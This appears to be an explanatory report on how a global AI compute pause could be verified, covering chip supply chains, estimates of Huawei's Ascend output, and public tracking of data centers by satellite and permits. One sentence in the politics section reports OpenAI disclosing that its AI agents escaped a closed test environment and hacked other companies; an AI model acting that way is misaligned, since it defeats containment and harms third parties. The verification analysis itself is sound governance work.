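# Verifying a pause on AI computing power: public monitoring and intelligence agencies

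## What would a compute pause have to verify, and who could do it?

A compute pause is a binding halt or cap on the computing power that developers use to make AI more capable. No such pause is in force, but several groups have drafted international agreements that would create one. The drafts focus mainly on AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI models. A government that accepts a pause gives up something valuable, so it will want to know whether its rivals are complying too. Researchers and journalists can monitor the chip industry through public information, and intelligence agencies can monitor it in secret. Inspectors could also enter facilities if an agreement allowed it.

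### Why AI development depends on chips

A modern AI model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers, sometimes trillions, called weights. The developer sets their values through training, which means repeatedly giving the model examples or tasks, measuring how far its output falls short, and adjusting the weights slightly. Almost all of this computation is multiplication and addition. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations that a chip or group of chips can perform each second.

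Ordinary processors are far too slow for these sums. AI chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, perform thousands at the same time. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision common in training. Analysts measure stocks of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing performance. Developers network many chips together into a GPU cluster, usually inside one data center. Very few chip factories, known as fabs, can make chips this advanced.

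Large training runs need many chips. An H100 running at half its top speed would need about 63 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and a thousand H100s would need 23 days. That is a modest amount of computation for a 2025 model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both from that year, at four and five times that figure. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for almost eight months at that speed.

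Drafters focus on chips first because the hardware is expensive and has few other uses, and frontier development takes thousands of units. Better algorithms also advance AI, but an idea has no building or power line to monitor. Scher and colleagues accept this and would also restrict some research, using interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

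Discussions of a pause often conflate monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring means collecting facts, such as how many chips a fab made, who bought them and where they are now. Verification means judging from those facts whether a party has kept the agreement, and it ends in a compliance finding. Enforcement is whatever the other parties do in response to that finding.

Monitoring, verification and enforcement are separate jobs, and different people can do them. For example, a satellite picture might show a building with far more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs. Taking the picture and asking who owns the building is monitoring. Deciding that the building holds more AI chips than permitted, and is not a cryptocurrency mine, is verification. Imposing trade sanctions would be enforcement. A research group can monitor without anyone's permission, but its conclusions are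 not binding. A government can impose sanctions without showing its evidence to anyone.

### The three tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) has the most useful breakdown of the technical work. Both authors belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. They derive three tasks from the principle that any stock of chips large enough to break an agreement has to be under some form of control.

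One task is to keep monitored chips within the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten assume, as Scher and colleagues do, that owners would move their chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. Tamper-proof cameras would watch the machines, and instruments outside the chips would measure power draw and network traffic. Mechanisms on the chips could report what the chips were doing. Verifiers could also rerun the owner's declared work and check whether the results matched. Much of this is meant to distinguish training new models from inference, which is running existing ones. If doubt remained, the operator would switch off the hardware and verifiers would confirm that it stayed off.

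Verifiers would also bring every new chip under monitoring, following each one from the fab through testing and packaging to a monitored facility. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies make the key components. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They think a secret fab for frontier AI chips is currently infeasible because such a plant would be so large and complex.

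The remaining task is to find existing chips that somebody has hidden. Owners would declare most chips when an agreement took effect, and verifiers would have to search for the rest. If the parties already controlled new production, verifiers would need to search only once, because no new chips could reach a covert site afterwards.

Of the three tasks, the search for hidden chips depends most on public and secret information. Inspectors at a declared data center start with an address and an inventory, and people tracking chips at a fab start with a production line. Someone looking for a covert site has none of these and must infer it from sales records, building permits, satellite pictures, electricity use, informants or whistleblowers. If the search fails, it also undermines the other two tasks, because the system then covers only the chips that parties chose to show. The search gets harder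 as algorithms improve, because a violator can do the same damage with fewer chips in a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection worsens sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Detecting hidden computing capacity has received less attention than it deserves. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals by task and found that most of the effort goes into controlling known sites. They found no measures for detecting hidden capacity in two of the eight.

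There is reason to be less confident than they are about the other tasks, though. Their confidence rests on two fallbacks, cutting the power to a data center and halting chip production, which are technically simple but would be drastic policies. Their analysis sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and it does not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. A government could declare its fabs and then falsify the production records, so outside information would also be useful for checking the declared numbers.

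### How strict the limits are

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from superhuman AI. Their draft is among the strictest and gives the clearest picture of what verifiers might have to do. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban on post-training, the further training of an existing model, would begin at 10^23 FLOP. People could continue using current AI, but nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit into two servers.

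Three other 2025 proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey also give figures: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The table lists these figures as the survey reports them. The conversions into H100s are approximate and assume 10^15 FLOP/s per chip.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Training regulated above | Limits on computing speed or chips |
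|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s); licence above 10^17 (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s); licence above 10^18 (1,000 H100s) |

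The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, and the choice between them largely determines how hard verification is. Breaking a ban at 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about 65,000 H100s running at half speed, which is a lot of hardware to hide. A hundred H100s could break a ban at 10^24 FLOP in under eight months. Scher and colleagues defend the lower threshold by arguing that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce dangerous abilities, and that setting the threshold too high could be catastrophic. They also expect models trained at any given scale to become more capable as algorithms and data improve. A high threshold is therefore easier to police but may allow the dangerous abilities it is meant to prevent.

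The 16-chip cap looks nearly impossible to enforce from outside, since no satellite can pick out two servers in an office. But it leaves verifiers some margin, because sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Missing a few twenty-chip sites would therefore matter little, unless their owner could make them work together. Koopmanschap and Barten list several trends that will make any threshold harder to maintain, including training across scattered machines with slow connections.

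### Who could do the checking

Public monitors are researchers, journalists, companies and residents who use only information that anyone may obtain and check. The research organisation Epoch AI, for example, identifies likely data centers from public sources and earlier research, then confirms the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. Public monitors need no treaty or security clearance, and some are already at work. However, they cannot force anyone to answer questions, and they do best with large sites whose owners have not tried to hide them.

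Intelligence agencies can look for what a government deliberately hides. They recruit human sources and use national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signal interception), none of which requires the other side's consent. Six of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey include satellite surveillance, but only two include cyber or signals intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it is hard to estimate from public information how small a covert site the agencies could find. The agencies' secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to test what they report.

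Inspectors with access can count the chips, read the serial numbers and attach instruments. There is no real substitute yet for inspectors in keeping monitored chips within the rules, and seven of the eight proposals include them. They need an agreement that grants them access, and companies and governments will worry about what else they might learn. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan. Routine inspectors go only to declared sites, which an owner or government has reported. For undeclared sites, six of the proposals provide for challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspect site at short notice and at another party's demand. Public monitors, an intelligence agency or a whistleblower would first have to raise the suspicion.

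### Where the politics stand in late 2026

Some of the pressure for such a mechanism now comes from the AI industry. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier".

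Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the full statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories see a real risk that automating AI research will push progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and they say competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement had 1,224 signatories when Mowshowitz wrote and 1,324 in a 2 August post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

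The statement does not call for a pause now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes a policy expert who had spoken to many signatories and found that they wanted the option of a pause rather than an immediate one. Experts also told her that no company can credibly slow down by itself, and that the companies are looking for neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. The signatories are a small share of the workforce, about 10 percent at Anthropic and 3 percent at OpenAI by a rough tally in Mowshowitz's post, but they include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the statement.

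President Trump has rejected a slowdown. In mid-September, two days after Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the industry to slow down, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 26 September he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (Al Jazeera, 2026, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

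On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement named with the administration's preferred term for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), they promised internal controls, an independent audit of those controls, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Such an audit checks whether a company follows its own procedures, whereas verifying a compute pause would require counting chips, including those that a company or a foreign government would prefer to leave out.

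The United States and China are now holding some discussions about AI safety, but they have few mechanisms for acting on them. In September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for these discussions, as the title of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) indicates. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks, that Trump opposed global regulation, and that the Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism.

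The most concrete result was US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's announcement afterwards that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action that uses AI. His account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no shared limit on computing power. The United States unilaterally limits China's access to chips. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can buy under license, and in the week of the summit the Commerce Department tightened the rules again to cover overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

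## What can the public learn about where AI chips are made and who buys them?

Anyone searching for hidden chips first needs to estimate how many chips exist. A handful of companies control each step in making them, and most publish accounts for their shareholders. Outsiders have used these accounts to estimate the world's stock of AI chips and, less reliably, how many each owner has. The same methods work much worse for China, whose chipmakers disclose less.

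### From the lithography machine to the finished chip

An AI chip begins on a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto it. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also print AI chips, but with more steps and more waste. This equipment is expensive enough to leave a financial trail. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

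A fab turns the wafer into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. For advanced chips, the fab is almost always one of TSMC's. The big fabs are easy to find, and MacroPolo's *Making the AI Chip* maps the leading companies and countries at each stage of production. Satellite images can show a new fab being built, but they reveal little about what it makes once the roof is on. Epoch AI estimates output from TSMC's revenue for each generation of its manufacturing process.

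The logic die also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Epoch AI combines their disclosures with estimates of market size and each firm's share. The last step is advanced packaging, which mounts logic and memory side by side on a densely wired base. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI has only occasional reports of CoWoS capacity, so it interpolates between them.

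Memory and packaging are probably the best places to count AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. A fab could therefore hide a secret batch of AI dies among the far more numerous phone and computer processors, but a secret packaging order would take a noticeable share of a small market. In its public database, *AI Chip Components*, Epoch AI uses estimated chip sales to work out how many parts those chips needed, then compares the result with the supply of parts. A large surplus would suggest that someone was making uncounted chips.

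Trade data are of limited help. Reported chip imports and domestic production together account for only half of US chip consumption in 2023, according to AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025). Many chips enter the country inside servers, phones and other finished goods. Customs records are more useful when two countries have recorded the same trade, because their figures can be compared. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In a study listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

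Laboratories can also take a finished chip apart and identify who made the pieces. A teardown gives strong evidence of a chip's origin, but nobody can work out from a few samples how many such chips exist.

### Estimating output from wafers and memory

Chip accounting means comparing the number of chips made with the number whose owner or location is known. If a company does not disclose its sales, analysts have to estimate the first number from its inputs:

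Chips made ≈ the smallest of (wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ logic dies per chip), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip) and (packaging capacity)

Yield is the share of dies that work. The scarcest input limits how many chips a company can make, so one with plenty of wafers but little memory will make few chips.

For example, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, and roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Mizuho Securities put the 910C's yield at around 30 percent, as reported in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

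If SMIC used a tenth of those wafers, or 54,000 a year, for the 910C, it would get 4.3 million dies a year. Of these, 1.3 million would work, enough for about 650,000 chips at two dies per chip.

The one-tenth share is a guess, because outsiders cannot see how SMIC divides its wafers between AI chips and phone processors. With half that share and a 20 percent yield, the estimate falls to about 216,000. With twice the share and a 50 percent yield, it rises to almost 2.2 million, about ten times as many. These extremes are unlikely because errors in separate inputs sometimes cancel out, but a twofold error in one input alone makes the estimate wrong by a factor of two. Even for companies that publish accounts, the upper end of most 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is about twice the lower end.

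Memory also limits how many chips Huawei can make. Each 910C needs about eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce around 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. At that rate, Huawei could not complete 650,000 chips without foreign memory, even if SMIC made enough logic dies for them.

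Huawei found a way around that limit. Epoch AI's median estimate, published in September, is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. Half of them are a new model, the 950PR, which probably uses slower memory that CXMT already makes in quantity. Another 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Only 240,000 contain Chinese HBM, close to the number Patel and colleagues had expected Chinese memory to support. Their memory calculation held up well, but a government that had used it to predict Huawei's total output would have underestimated it by a factor of about five, in part because designers can switch to chips that don't need the scarce input.

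### Huawei's output in 2025

Huawei is a useful test because a government and several outside groups estimated its output for the same year. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025; *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*). He also warned Congress not to take comfort in the figure.

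Most outside estimates were much higher. A month earlier, Mizuho had predicted shipments of 700,000, and in September Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000. According to The Wire China, Nvidia told the US government that Huawei would sell a million, but Nvidia had an interest in making Huawei look strong because it wanted permission to sell more chips in China. Bloomberg's sources, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, said that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output.

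| Who made the estimate | When | Ascend chips in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho | May 2025 | 700,000 | Shipments of several models |
| Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | Production capacity |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | Units, including those with foreign dies |
| Nvidia | 2025 | 1 million | Sales |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2025 | About 300,000 | 910C only |
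| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | Units produced |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from chip parts that Huawei got from outside China. The analysis firm TechInsights (2025) examined the older Ascend 910B in 2024, and news reports that October said it had found a die made by TSMC. US export controls were supposed to stop TSMC from making such dies for Huawei. The firm then took apart a 910C and found that the key parts came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). The letter also says that TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the number at 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

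An analyst who looked only at Chinese fabs would have missed these dies. The teardown revealed the problem from a commercial product, without access to any factory, but only after TSMC had made a large number of dies for Huawei.

The higher estimates of total output were probably closer to the truth. Huawei had enough foreign dies and memory for far more than 200,000 chips, and its revenue also suggests higher output. Ben's Bites' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025. If Huawei had sold only 200,000 chips, that would be $37,500 per chip, almost the price of Nvidia's B300, which is several times as powerful.

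However, Huawei's revenue is also hard to reconcile with 800,000 chips, because the average price would then be only about $9,400. At $20,000 a chip, the price that Epoch AI assumes for a newer Ascend, Huawei would have sold 375,000. It may have made more chips than it sold, or sold many cheap 910Bs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls 800,000 a very aggressive assumption. Epoch AI's later figure supports SemiAnalysis less than it seems to, because Epoch AI takes some of its memory data from SemiAnalysis.

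Kessler may also have meant only the chips that Huawei could make entirely in China, in which case his estimate could be compatible with a much larger total. Patel and colleagues would still disagree, since they thought SMIC could make the dies for well over a million Ascends in 2025. The department's reasoning is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it left out the TSMC dies on purpose or underestimated Huawei.

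Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* reports that by December US officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. This looks too high, since Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is only 430,000 910Cs, and 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds. The low estimate in June supported the argument that export controls were working, and the high one in December supported the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 in China, though this does not prove that anyone distorted the estimates. The Select Committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, doubted the December figure and asked the Commerce Department for the evidence behind the H200 decision. He could base his objections on public estimates and the teardown.

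### Could someone build a secret fab?

Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert fab for frontier chips infeasible for now because of its size and complexity. It would also need equipment from very few suppliers, including ASML. If an agreement's threshold fell far enough, a violator could manage with a smaller and simpler fab. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even this fab would be easier to find than the data center that used its chips, so the search for hidden data centers would fail first. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips to make a covert fab harder to supply.

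China will likely depend on foreign machines for several more years. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines before 2030. Until then, SMIC will have to rely on DUV machines, which can produce AI chips, but ones well behind Nvidia's.

But a violator may not need the best chips, and export controls on older equipment have gaps. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese companies stockpiled machines in the months after the United States announced controls and before Japan and the Netherlands matched them, and that restricted machines can reach China through third countries. They add that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that can print 7-nanometre chips, can legally go to some SMIC plants. Huawei has backed its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, and is building fabs through a growing number of shell companies. If Chinese toolmakers could supply a whole production line, foreign sales records would no longer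 reveal a new fab.

Analysts outside China have found many of Huawei's fabs, though who owns them and what they will produce is disputed. This suggests that secret production inside a known fab is a more realistic danger than a secret fab. Under the same assumptions as before, one percent of SMIC's advanced wafers would yield about 65,000 Huawei 910C chips a year. At Huawei's advertised speed, those chips would match roughly 52,000 H100s, enough to violate even a ban set at 10^27 FLOP in about 15 months. Public data could not reveal a one percent diversion. The roughly 500,000 memory stacks the chips would need might attract more attention, but inspectors inside the fab would have a much better chance of catching the diversion.

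### Who owns the world's AI chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten take their worldwide figures from Epoch AI's ledger of chip owners. They report 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which 15.7 million belong to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

These figures are in H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google at around 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total, which fits a total of 20 million. It puts Chinese companies at just over 5 percent. The unit matters in a search because one of Google's newest chips in the ledger, the TPUv7, counts as 2.3 H100s. A million missing H100-equivalents could therefore be only about 430,000 physical chips if they were all TPUv7s.

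Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI "traced" the 15.7 million to their owners, which makes the process sound more exact than it is. Epoch AI did not follow individual chips. It starts with Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data center revenue. It then divides that half using analysts' estimates, which attribute about 21 percent of the revenue to Microsoft and 11 percent to Meta for 2024, and checks the results against what each company spent on equipment and buildings. This is a sensible way to estimate market shares, but it would not reveal a customer who had moved a few thousand chips to another building.

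Most of the 3.36 million are probably not hidden either. Epoch AI says this group includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own hardware, and national laboratories. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very loose, since someone could break even the most permissive proposed ban within a year with a far smaller cluster.

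On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) also corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and inflated both the total and the "other" group by about a million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say which version of the data they used. If they used the earlier one, the 3.36 million figure should be about 2.4 million. In March, Epoch AI (2026) had also cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed more about its volumes. Everyone could see these corrections because the data are open, but they also show how large the errors in published figures can be.

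The figure of 20.2 million is for the end of 2025 and is now badly out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole earlier stock. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million in the third quarter, and it lists a revision of the sales data on 24 November. If a pause began now, verifiers would have to account for at least twice as much computing power as Koopmanschap and Barten did.

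### An owner is not an address

Epoch AI's ownership data do not show which country a chip is in. A company may keep its chips in several countries, and a cloud company's customers may use them from another country. Epoch AI also counts most chips when the manufacturer records the sale. At that point the chips may have reached only the firm that builds the servers, and it may be weeks or months before they are in a working data center.

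Knowing who bought chips may not reveal where they are, especially if they have been smuggled. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and late 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. Sales records would identify the buyer of all 136,000 but would not help locate the other 50,000 or so. Those may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none did.

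Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and journalism account for almost 300,000. The rest depends largely on a guess about what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central assumption is a quarter, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. Its figure of 1.12 million for China excludes smuggled chips, so the country may have had over 50 percent more computing power than the ledger that Koopmanschap and Barten used would suggest.

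In that version of the data, Epoch AI could name the owners of 78 percent of the world's AI computing power but had identified the buildings that housed only 15 percent. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had linked an estimated 44 percent to 86 sites.

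## How completely can the public locate GPU clusters?

Epoch AI's data center database is the fullest public list of where AI chips are. Its estimated coverage had risen to 46 percent of the world's AI computing power by 3 December 2026. Most of the rest is probably uncatalogued rather than hidden, because Epoch AI began with the largest American sites and has yet to add many others. However, its methods work less well on smaller buildings, and most of the companies it has studied had announced their projects or applied for permits.

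### Finding a data center

Epoch AI's researchers usually read about a data center before they find it in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news stories, social media posts and other people's databases among the sources of leads. For example, a *New York Times* report alerted the researchers to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Once they knew the county, they searched satellite images of it and found a large area of newly cleared land, with buildings that matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also find sites by luck. While searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio, they came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby.

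From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse except for three kinds of equipment. Cooling units sit on the roof or beside the building and look like boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid, although in China it is often in its own building. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, with ten-metre pixels, can show land clearing and new roofs. Analysts need pixels of about 30 centimetres or less to count the fans on a cooling unit, and Epoch AI buys those images from commercial operators such as Vantor and Airbus.

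American permits provide much of the information missing from the images. A data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air. The application gives the number and size of the generators, and often the address, owner and blueprints. Generator capacity is often a fair guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than they would need to run at full load. Some local governments don't put their permits online, and the rules differ even more between countries.

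### Estimating power and chips

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much computing equipment a building can hold. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

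IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. The overhead allows for the heat from lighting and power supplies. Total facility power, which includes the cooling itself, is typically 1.2 to 1.4 times the IT power. If nobody has disclosed how many chips a building holds, Epoch AI estimates the number from the IT power:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

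This second overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking around the AI chips. It is about 1.74 for servers built around Nvidia's GB200. Images cannot show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers the chip type from its estimates of what the owner had bought about three months earlier.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each at 103 megawatts. The first building has GB200 servers, whose GPUs draw about 1,200 watts each. Dividing 103 million watts by 1,200 × 1.74 gives about 49,000 GPUs, close to the 50,000 that Epoch AI assumes. Each GPU performs like 2.5 H100s, so the building has roughly 125,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's own figures are 127,000 for the building and 1.02 million for the whole site.

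The cooling step is the least reliable because the equipment's real capacity can be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice, and judges that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The table shows how such errors would affect an estimate for Abilene based only on the cooling equipment.

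| Abilene | Central estimate | Power off by a factor of 1.4 | Power off by a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power of one building | 103 MW | 74 to 144 MW | 52 to 206 MW |
| GPUs in one building | 50,000 | 36,000 to 70,000 | 25,000 to 100,000 |
| H100-equivalents in one building | 127,000 | 91,000 to 178,000 | 64,000 to 254,000 |
| H100-equivalents in all eight | 1.02 million | 0.73 to 1.43 million | 0.51 to 2.04 million |

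The true uncertainty at Abilene is much smaller because the companies have published so much. Crusoe, the site's developer, had reported 103 MW per building. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, exactly six times Crusoe's figure. Epoch AI also compared six estimates of a building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. An analyst looking at a covert site would have none of these disclosures, so the uncertainty would be roughly as wide as the ranges in the last column.

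Other checks on the cooling model are encouraging but don't prove much. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 percent of that value, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated the total capacity of one building's seven cooling towers at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW of IT power per building, so even an accurate estimate of cooling capacity would have been a poor guide to the computing equipment inside. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for hotter chips.

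The analyst also has to recognise the equipment. When Epoch AI first studied Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts. It caught the mistake because that figure was impossible for a building of that size, but it might have missed a smaller error of the same kind.

### Comparing images with what companies say

Satellite images are most useful for checking a claim about a known place. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) gives an example from Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the data center company Khazna was building a 100 MW site. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the site's outline and disturbed soil, so the claim was accurate.

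On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and images from May and June showed workers still covering the ground with what looked like concrete slabs. The steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. The study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the schedule also slipped. Khazna had first promised a working data center by the third quarter of 2025, a date that anyone with an internet connection could have seen was unrealistic. It later moved the end of an "initial project phase" to December 2026.

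The study's other case is xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, now called Colossus 1. Epoch AI estimated 200 to 500 MW from the cooling equipment, and the published capacity was 300 MW. This is a weak test, because a published capacity of 200 MW or 500 MW would also have fit the estimate. The local utility had said that xAI wanted 300 MW from the grid, and the site also had its own gas turbines, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

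The analyst got a tighter estimate from one of the site's substations. It was about the same size as another on the site that the utility had labelled as 150 MW, so the analyst inferred that it could supply 150 MW too. The utility's plans confirmed this. The utility had published an annotated satellite image of the site, which helped.

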